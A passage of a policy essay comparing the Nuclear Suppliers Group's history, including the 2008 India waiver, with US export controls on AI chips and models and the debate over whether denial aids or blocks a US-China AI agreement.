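In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history drawn from British archives, notes that the reactor came without safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections and accounting. One reason was that the two governments made the deal before the IAEA existed. The United States supplied heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The reactor produced plutonium as it ran, and India extracted some of it.

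According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India’s nuclear programme even in 1960s*, American diplomats warned India in November 1970 that using this plutonium in any nuclear explosive, even a peaceful one, would be incompatible with the supply agreements. Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) recounts that Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy".

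Suppliers already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, which had met since 1971 to work out which exports needed safeguards under the NPT. But its link to the treaty kept out France, a major exporter that had refused to sign. Kissinger chose to start again with a small, secret meeting, and the United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The Soviets agreed to come, but the French hesitated because they feared poorer countries would see a "cartel" of nuclear haves. American officials thought West Germany and Japan would probably stay away if France did.

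Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus, that no decision would affect contracts already signed, and that the meetings would be confidential. The seven governments first met in London on 25 April 1975. Canada wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear plants (full-scope safeguards). France wanted to require safeguards only on what the supplier had sold, because it thought the wider condition would impose NPT obligations on states that had rejected the treaty. Kissinger did not press the point, and because the group needed consensus, the guidelines it completed that November left the wider condition out.

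Even so, the guidelines closed many gaps. A buyer had to promise not to use its imports in a nuclear explosive, to guard them against theft and to accept safeguards on them. Suppliers promised restraint in selling equipment for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The group had planned to keep its work secret, but press reports and complaints from developing countries persuaded it to go public, and the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978.

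By then the group had stopped holding full meetings, and it did not hold another until 1991. France opposed further meetings because it feared the reaction in the developing world, and President Carter's administration had turned its attention to reprocessing. Stewart argues that the gap between meetings had serious consequences. As early as 1976, British officials suspected that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters. These electrical devices have many industrial uses, and some can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The guidelines covered only equipment made specially for nuclear use. Britain restricted its own exports and then approached other manufacturing countries one at a time. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

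The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War brought the suppliers back together. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had used ordinary industrial goods to make nuclear equipment that suppliers would not have sold it. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the group adopted a second list, for dual-use goods, and finally made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. France, which joined the NPT that year, had dropped its objection.

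### How the group works

The NSG now has 48 member governments and no secretariat. Its first list covers nuclear material and purpose-built equipment, and is called the Trigger List because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards. To buy from it, a country without nuclear weapons must have all its nuclear activities under safeguards and promise not to pass on the most sensitive items without the supplier's consent. The second list covers dual-use goods, which suppliers should withhold if they might end up in a weapons programme or an uninspected nuclear plant. Since 2004 the guidelines have also included a "catch-all" for unlisted goods that a buyer may intend for a bomb.

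These rules are not binding under international law, and each member applies them through its own licensing system. Members tell each other when they refuse to sell a dual-use item, and a government that receives the same request should consult the one that refused before approving it. Each of CoCom's members could veto another's sales, but a member of this group can make a sale even if all the others object. Changing the guidelines or admitting a new member requires consensus, so a single government can keep a country out of the group.

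### Article IV and the charge of discrimination

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". It also commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But states must exercise the right in conformity with Articles I and II, which ban spreading and acquiring the bomb. Article III also requires safeguards on nuclear exports.

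The NSG operates outside the NPT, and most of the treaty's parties had no part in writing its rules. Hibbs (2013), in *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls*, traces the group's legitimacy problems to this. The 1978 guidelines already went beyond the NPT by restricting enrichment, reprocessing and the resale of imports. Since 2003, Iran has defended its nuclear programme by appealing to Articles IV and VI of the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose mostly developing member countries include a majority of the NPT's parties, has also challenged American leadership on nonproliferation. Many of its members are unwilling to accept further trade controls until the nuclear powers share their technology and disarm.

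The suppliers reply that restraint is part of the treaty. In its official account of itself, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the NSG points out that Article III places its duty on "each State Party", so each exporter must judge its own sales. The NSG acknowledges the complaint that it has set conditions for states that had no say in them. But it maintains that suppliers have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. It gives no figures to support these claims.

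The charge of discrimination is weakest against full-scope safeguards, the condition that a buyer put all its nuclear plants under inspection. A committee of the NPT's 1990 review conference recommended this condition before the NSG adopted it, and the treaty's parties endorsed it in 1995. States outside the group therefore did accept its most important rule, though not when it was drafted. The charge is stronger against the limits on enrichment and reprocessing, which the NSG tightened in 2011, because a country can put every plant it has under inspection and still be unable to buy the technology. Suppliers answer that signing the treaty does not guarantee that a country will comply with it, as Iraq showed. But a party that has kept its promises has no way to appeal against a supplier's suspicion.

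Some suppliers recognised the problem early. In 1981 Britain took a proposal for controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee instead of the NSG. British officials said one reason was that developing countries were less likely to attack the committee as a club of nuclear haves, since its authority came from the treaty. In 1991 Russian diplomats suggested that the revived NSG should include major customers such as India, but Moscow went along with the meeting when they were left out.

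Hibbs considers replacing the NSG's rules with a treaty on nuclear trade that all states would negotiate. However, existing controls might lose authority during the talks, and rich and poor countries might never agree on terms. The alternative is gradual reform, in which the group would formally commit to Article IV and hold its own members to the guidelines. In its statement to the 2026 review conference of the NPT, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented its controls as a contribution to the "inalienable right". The conference did not settle the matter, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) indicates.

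### The 2008 waiver for India

For sixteen years the rule adopted in Warsaw barred most nuclear trade with India, which had weapons and would not open all its plants to inspectors. In 2005 the United States agreed with India to seek an exception, and on 6 September 2008 the NSG granted one. The text, in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, takes note of the following commitments by India:

- to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, and place the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards;
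- to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for the civilian plants;
- to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that do not have it;
- to run an effective export control system and follow the NSG's guidelines and lists;
- to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and work towards a treaty to end the production of material for bombs.

In return, NSG members may sell India reactors, fuel and dual-use goods for its safeguarded civilian plants. They must still exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.

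India gave up less than this list suggests. In its separation plan, it placed 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still being built, under safeguards and kept the rest and its weapons plants closed to inspectors. Its moratorium on testing remained voluntary. The waiver sets no automatic penalty for another test and only provides for the suppliers to meet if any of them thinks events require it.

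Critics called the waiver a reward for staying outside the NPT, because countries such as Brazil and South Africa had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all their nuclear activities to qualify for the same trade, while India qualified with its arsenal intact. Hibbs writes that the decision broke the link to the NPT that the suppliers had created by requiring full-scope safeguards. Critics also feared that imported fuel would free India's limited domestic uranium for bombs. Mukherji (2026) returned to the risk of an arms race in *Can Australian uranium fuel India’s nuclear future without sparking arms race?*, when Australia and India completed arrangements for long-term uranium sales in July 2026. Those exports will be subject to IAEA safeguards, according to IANS's *Pact with Australia paves way for India’s nuclear power projects* (2026), but safeguards on imported fuel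 cannot prevent a country from using more of its own uranium for weapons.

Defenders of the waiver argue that the old rule had stopped working. India had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and was not going to give them up. The waiver brought more of its plants under inspection and tied its exports to the suppliers' standards. As a bargain with India alone, that was reasonable, but it also showed other countries that a state could hold out for decades and then get better terms than those that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

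Pakistan asked for treatment similar to India's and did not get it, but China supplied it with reactors anyway. China had joined the NSG in 2004 and argued that an agreement older than its membership covered further reactors for Pakistan's Chashma site. The United States disagreed but could not block the sale. Russia had strained the rules earlier, in the 1990s, when its plans to supply India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant worried other members. Hibbs lists both countries' reactor exports as failures to comply with the guidelines.

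India applied to join the NSG in 2016. Parekh's *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* lists legitimacy and better access to advanced nuclear technology among its aims. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says India's and Pakistan's bids were refused because both countries are outside the NPT. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a page from the Indian news outlet ThePrint, blames China for keeping India out. Both explanations can be true. Under the NSG's criteria, governments "should" consider whether an applicant belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty. This leaves room for an exception, but any one member can block it. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India was still outside the NSG, although it had joined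 the other three main export control regimes between 2016 and 2018.

### The argument that denial builds capability

Many Indians conclude from this history that denial makes a capable country stronger. Goswami gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a February 2026 paper from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. Goswami judges a denial regime first by the suppliers' position, which depends on how much of the supply chain they control and how well they cooperate.

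| | Wide cooperation among suppliers | Little cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight control of the supply chain** | "Iron Gate": nuclear technology | "Fragile Bloc": US limits on supercomputers for India |
| **Loose control** | "Paper Wall": biotechnology | "Hollow Threat": US limits on encryption in the 1990s |

In a second grid, Goswami sorts the targeted countries by their own research ability and their access to other partners. India's space programme had both, and Goswami expects a country in that position to emerge stronger from denial. In nuclear technology, India had the ability but few partners, and it mastered the whole fuel cycle slowly and at great expense. Pakistan relied on China and North Korea. North Korea had neither ability nor partners when it tried to get advanced chipmaking technology, and it is the example of successful denial.

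Goswami advises suppliers to attempt full denial only when they jointly control a large share of world capacity (70%, for illustration). If the target country has strong research, they should limit controls in fast-moving fields to five to seven years and offer some engagement. Goswami thinks the NSG's mistake with India was to keep the same restrictions while Indian engineers learned to do without imports. On this view, American chip controls will slow China for three to five years and leave it a more independent competitor within a decade.

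The framework is useful for asking why the same policy worked in one country and failed in another, but some of its history is wrong. Goswami counts Russia as a partner outside the NSG at key moments for India, but the Soviet Union was one of the group's seven founders. Russian sales to India are therefore evidence of weak discipline inside the group, which would belong under cooperation in the grid. Goswami also treats Iraq in the 1980s as a complete success for denial, including military action. But Iraq obtained much of what it needed through gaps in the controls, and the NSG wrote its dual-use list partly in response. The thresholds are illustrative and not based on data, as Goswami acknowledges, so the framework is easier to use for sorting past cases than for predicting new ones.

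### What denial cost India

The cryogenic rocket engine is the Indian example most often cited. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and they can lift heavy satellites to high orbits because they get more push from each kilogram of fuel. In 1991 a Soviet agency, Glavkosmos, agreed to sell India engines and the technology to make them. The United States objected that the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and in May 1992 it imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and India's space agency. The following year Russia agreed to supply finished engines without the know-how.

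India began its own project in 1994. The first flight of the Indian engine failed in April 2010, and the next, in January 2014, succeeded. Meanwhile India paid a European company to launch its heavier communications satellites. Goswami puts the space programme among the cases with good alternative partners, but here the partner gave in to American pressure. It is also hard to credit the embargo with the engine, because India had already decided to learn to build engines itself when it tried to buy the technology. The embargo cut it off from the partner that would have taught it.

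The US embargo delayed India's cryogenic engine by perhaps two decades but did little to hold back its missiles. Military planners generally prefer solid fuel, which can sit in a missile for years, to liquid hydrogen, which crews must load shortly before launch. In April 2012, before the engine had flown successfully, India tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuelled missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres.

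The supercomputer case is closer to the chip controls. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India the Cray machine it wanted and offered a less powerful one for weather forecasting. India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988, and three years later the centre produced the PARAM 8000, which linked many small processors. The machine was a real achievement, although its processors were British. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, the United States imposed wide restrictions on supercomputer exports.

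Goswami reports that India's national supercomputing programme, started in 2015, has installed 37 machines with a combined speed of around 40 petaflops, or 40 million billion operations a second, and that about half their content is made in India. El Capitan, a single American machine, has exceeded 1,700 petaflops. AIRAWAT, an Indian system that Goswami singles out for its rank of 75th in the world, runs on Nvidia processors. Three decades after the Cray refusal, India could design and assemble such computers but still depended on American companies for the processors, their most important part. The early embargo gave Indian engineers a reason to work around missing hardware, but it did not give India an industry that could make it.

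The losses in nuclear power are easier to measure. In the 1980s India planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it reached only about 2,700. Its reactors were also short of fuel. According to India's state nuclear operator, they ran at about 50% of capacity in the financial year that began in April 2008, just before the waiver. Four years later, with imported uranium available for the safeguarded reactors and more coming from Indian mines, they ran at about 80%. Domestic mining accounts for part of the increase, so the increase is a rough upper limit on how much the fuel embargo was reducing output at existing plants by the end.

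South Korea is an imperfect comparison because it grew rich much faster. It joined the NPT in 1975, bought its first power reactors from American and Canadian companies, learned to build its own and later exported four to the United Arab Emirates. It has about 26 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, while India, whose first power reactors started in 1969, has about 9. Goswami concedes that India's route to the full fuel cycle involved "huge costs and delays" that outside help could have reduced.

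Denial explains only part of the shortfall. Indian laws of 1962 and 2010 restricted private and foreign investment in nuclear power until December 2025, according to India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support*. The 2010 law, passed after the waiver, exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident, and Western reactor makers stayed away. The suppliers largely caused the fuel shortage before the waiver, but Indian policy was the main cause of the shortfall in the seventeen years after it.

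India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, according to the Government of India's *69th GC of the IAEA India's National Statement* (2025), and the plan gives a large role to reactors of Indian design. But the government has decided that it cannot rely on them alone, and 52 years after the CIRUS plutonium test it is again looking for foreign reactors. In August 2026 it moved to open the sector to private and foreign investors with proven technology, according to The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026).

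## The charge that access to AI chips is discriminatory

Developing countries that object to the Nuclear Suppliers Group can appeal to Article IV of the NPT, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, but no treaty gives any country a right to AI chips. The charge that American controls discriminate therefore rests on trade law, non-binding UN resolutions and a general argument about fairness.

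China has made the most formal complaint. In December 2022, two months after the first chip rule, it opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members promise each other equal treatment in trade. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO, and the dispute has produced no ruling. Chinese diplomats also make the charge at the UN, usually on behalf of developing countries as a whole.

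Leaders of other large developing countries talk more about scarcity than about American law. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the Global South was short of computing power, talent, data and money. That July Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned the BRICS group of emerging economies against letting AI become the privilege of a few countries. Both arguments would hold without export controls, because a country too poor to build data centres would still lack chips.

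### The three tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave many governments a grievance of their own, because it ranked them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), as the rule was formally called, divided the world like this:

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No national cap |
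| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 17 of the 27 EU members | A cap for each country |
| Third | China, Macau, Russia, Iran and other states under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap, and a government could double it by reaching a security agreement with Washington. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for trusted status, which would have let it install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

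American cloud companies had an easier route. They could build in any middle-tier country with a single approval, as long as they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one of those countries. India or Malaysia could therefore have hosted far more chips than its cap allowed, if American companies owned them.

The cap had no practical effect on most poor countries, where nobody was planning to install 50,000 advanced chips, but it mattered to countries with large data-centre plans. India's public AI programme had gathered about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, and Indian companies would have drawn on the same national allowance. India's electronics industry association expected little effect at first, but it warned that planned data centres needing several hundred thousand GPUs might have to shrink or wait.

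The strongest public protest came from Europe. The tiers divided the EU's single market, with Germany in the first and Poland, Portugal and Greece, all NATO members, in the second. Two European commissioners said on the day of the announcement that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", and Polish ministers asked Washington to reconsider. Southeast Asian and Gulf governments mostly preferred private talks. Microsoft, which had data centres in many of the capped countries, argued that the rule would send those countries to Chinese suppliers.

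The Trump administration accepted part of the charge when it abandoned the rule in May 2025. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

### Deals in place of tiers

Saudi Arabia and the UAE had needed licences for advanced chips since October 2023, and dropping the tiers did not change that. Both governments bargained for access. The UAE pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. When Trump visited the Gulf that May, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building in the UAE.

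The actual licences came more slowly and were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

The Gulf states did much better from bilateral deals than they would have under the Diffusion Rule's tiers. But the rule had at least offered every middle-tier country the same cap and published the conditions for raising it. Bilateral deals depend on what a government can offer, and few developing countries can offer investment on the Gulf states' scale.

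### What the remote-access rule does to third countries

The November 2026 rule brought back a list of countries, this time Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where only buyers with American parent companies are exempt from the new licence requirement. In the rule, BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licensing and a lower standing in the American export control system.

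An earlier draft named seven countries, including Norway and South Africa, according to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026), a Korean report that cites the news site The Information. Norway had been in the first tier under the Diffusion Rule. The final list contains no European country.

It is hard to know how much business the rule will cost. Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32% of the data-centre capacity now running in the four Southeast Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45%. Southeast Asian banks are the largest known lenders to these projects, with 31% of syndicated loans, so they will bear some of the losses along with Chinese tenants. The part of the rule that covers data centres everywhere has also put deals in Japan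 under review, and it could reach centres in Finland that serve TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

Malaysia has the most at stake. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion). A property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centres, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But the manager also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. Centres that mainly host shopping or social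 media services are less exposed.

The Malaysian government has largely gone along with the rule. Two days after Washington released the text, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked American officials how the licences would work and what services operators could still sell to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based rental firm, and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia's investment agency had to warn operators not to house or serve any of the seven. The government was already considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026).

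According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would not accept limits on Chinese or other foreign companies that wanted to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. The American condition is separate from the remote-access rule, which concerns chips entering Malaysia. Anwar defended accepting the condition by saying that "we have no other choice" if the industry was to advance. Five days later he called the American restrictions quite worrying but under control, and asked two ministers to assess them, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

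Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, says the rule creates a two-tier market, in which local and other non-American operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. Brazil's government also said it was assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule could affect the federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer, as well as private data centres Brazil has been trying to attract. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, notes that the rule sets up a licensing system, not an embargo, but that Washington decides by its own security criteria.

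American officials can fairly answer that the rule is aimed at China, and the Megaspeed case suggests that their worry about chips being passed on had some basis. Most countries can still buy advanced chips without a licence. The exceptions are the five, the arms-embargoed states and two other groups for which, according to Morrison Foerster, the new rule restored older licensing requirements. The last three groups are long-standing and include states as different as Armenia, Bahrain and Belarus, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

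This answers the claim that Washington is keeping AI from the developing world, but it is a weaker answer to a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers. That company needs a licence to equip a data centre in Johor, while an American competitor there does not, because the exemption depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, not on either company's conduct. Under the NSG's rules, a buyer can at least qualify by accepting inspections.

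### The votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly came closest to endorsing the charge on 24 December 2021, when it adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology. In it, the Assembly complained of "undue restrictions" on exports of materials, equipment and technology to developing countries for peaceful purposes, and urged states to drop restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. The resolution covers dual-use technology in general, not just AI. Western governments opposed it as an attempt to weaken the existing export control regimes.

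The vote was 78 in favour and 53 against, with 55 abstentions. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, so even if every vote in favour came from the bloc, some fifty of its members did not support the resolution. One possible reason is that some developing countries are suppliers themselves. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution in December 2022, again on a divided vote.

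China won much wider support for a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 countries as sponsors and the support of the United States. An American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI had also passed without a vote that March, with more than 120 sponsors. The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Beijing can read those words as a criticism of export controls, but Washington evidently did not think they committed it to anything. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, criticised American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI on the same occasion.

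Developing countries have agreed much more readily to ask for training, infrastructure and cooperation than to condemn export controls. A government could do both, and may have practical reasons for not voting against a supplier. But the record does not support Chinese claims to speak for the developing world on chip controls in particular.

A third text is the set of eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, endorsed in 2019. The tenth states that policy measures taken under the convention "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses" of intelligent autonomous technologies. The United States, China, Russia and India all agreed to it. It is AI's closest equivalent to Article IV, but it is not binding, and it does not cover US export rules because it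 applies only to measures taken under the convention.

China's foreign ministry still uses the language of equal access. *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a spokesman who called in September 2026 for the UN to be the main channel and for a "fair and equitable" system. Another spokesperson, asked in November about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups, according to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 界面.

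### The letter on Mythos and Fable

Until June 2026 the argument was about hardware. On 12 June BIS directed Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before providing its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that BIS cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against use in cyberattacks. They call the directive the first use of US export controls on an AI model. The Diffusion Rule had included a control on model weights, but BIS never enforced it.

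Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The directive distinguished only between Americans and everyone else, so it treated Britain the same as China and rich countries the same as poor ones. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, although many have since become US citizens and would not count as foreign.

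Most of the documented reaction came from companies. Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, released a new model the next day and advertised that any business could download and run it regardless of borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its own model as free of the risk of export controls. Among public authorities, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the directive. The advertising may have been a response, but training such models takes longer than a day or two, so the projects must have been under way already.

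The Commerce Department had reversed the ban on Fable by 1 July, and in November Anthropic put a newer version, Fable 5.2, on general sale. It is less clear whether the control on Mythos remains. The department had authorised the release of Mythos to selected trusted partners, but the reversal that Graylin and Rosenwasser describe covered only Fable. Anthropic now offers the latest Mythos only to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that apply for it, but this screening does not show whether foreign applicants also still need an American licence.

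The episode strengthened one part of the complaint. Governments keep the chips they have already bought when American policy changes, but they can lose access overnight to an American model they use over the internet. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls this a "kill switch" and expects it to make other countries less willing to give up Chinese models.

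### Who gains from the complaint, and China's own controls

Chinese companies gain customers when American supply looks unreliable. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, Chinese models with published weights rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the leading models in 2026. Much of that rise probably reflects low prices, and OpenRouter's users are a small and unusually price-conscious group. Still, each new American restriction gives Chinese sellers another argument, and Chinese diplomats have a receptive audience for it. China benefits from the complaint of discrimination, which is a reason for caution when its officials raise it but does not show that the complaint is wrong.

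China has also begun to write such controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model abroad, though foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology already public, including open-source releases, would be exempt. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. It also said one aim was to prevent misuse, which is close to the American justification for the Anthropic letter.

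The exemption matters to developing countries because they can run a model with published weights on their own machines, and no government can switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend such models as a hedge against losing American ones, but warn that the hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume. If Beijing stopped its laboratories from publishing their best models, countries that had moved from American to Chinese AI would again depend on a foreign government's licensing decisions. MacCarthy already saw signs of this in July. The draft list does not go that far, but it weakens China's claim to oppose restriction on principle.

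### Pax Silica and India's place in it

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar and the UAE joined the following month. India was not among the founders, which drew criticism from opposition politicians there, but it signed the group's declaration in February 2026 during an AI summit in New Delhi. Earlier that month, India and the United States had agreed to increase their trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment.

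The group's membership makes it hard to describe as a club of Western technology holders. India waited 34 years for its nuclear waiver, but with chips it moved from the middle tier to a partnership in little more than a year, without a long campaign against the rules. India once spoke for excluded countries but now has a stake in the supply chain that China calls exclusive, so smaller developing countries have lost a powerful advocate.

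The declaration is a statement of intent, however, and gives no member a right to chips. Singapore was one of the first to sign, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences. India is not on that list, but the rule allows the commerce secretary to add countries.

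## Denial as leverage for an agreement, or as an obstacle to one

India could join Pax Silica because Washington wanted it as a partner. Washington wants to hold China back, but any verified limit on the most advanced AI models would need China's agreement. Supporters of the chip controls expect pressure to bring China to agree eventually, while critics think it makes agreement less likely. Some hawks believe no agreement on AI could work, in which case the controls do no diplomatic harm.

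### Pressure before talks

Chris McGuire argues for pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led US policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He wrote the piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026.

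McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest, because a terrorist who used an AI model to build a biological weapon could harm both. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind the United States. In his view, they believe they can close the gap, which he put at eight months, so a limit that froze it would not appeal to them. They also don't expect the United States to punish them for breaking an agreement. He argues that an effective agreement is out of reach as long as they hold both beliefs.

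He sees three ways for Washington to change this. It could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope for good behaviour. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every loophole in the controls until the American lead grew to 18 or 24 months. He prefers pressure because China would then see American models as a danger to its own security, and would value even modest limits on them. China would have little to bargain with, but he thinks it would be more likely to comply, since it would expect the better American models to detect any cheating.

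McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks. Under his plan, Washington would offer China some restraint on American AI rather than access to chips. The controls would serve to worsen China's prospects if it refused.

Some people who want a negotiated slowdown for safety reasons would use the controls as something to trade within an agreement. They point out that states disarm as part of a treaty, not before it. If Washington sold China the chips now, it would have less to exchange for limits later, and China would have a better chance of winning a race and so less reason to stop. They add that lifting the controls would not undo the diplomatic damage they have already done. Others who want a slowdown disagree on this last point. They think the United States has plenty of leverage but very little Chinese trust, and that withdrawing a hostile measure would restore at least some trust.

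Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Washington should therefore, they say, threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

So far Washington has allowed chip sales to China in return for money. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales there in return for 15% of the revenue, after Trump first asked for 20%, as Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction*. The H200 decision that December followed the same pattern. Neither arrangement required China to promise anything about its AI. Beijing also put a low value on what it was offered. According to Lawfare, it discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, although the chip was better than the domestic ones available to them, because it wanted them to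 buy from Chinese chipmakers. Newer chips, or the machines for making them, might be worth more to Beijing in a negotiation.

### Amodei on chips and China

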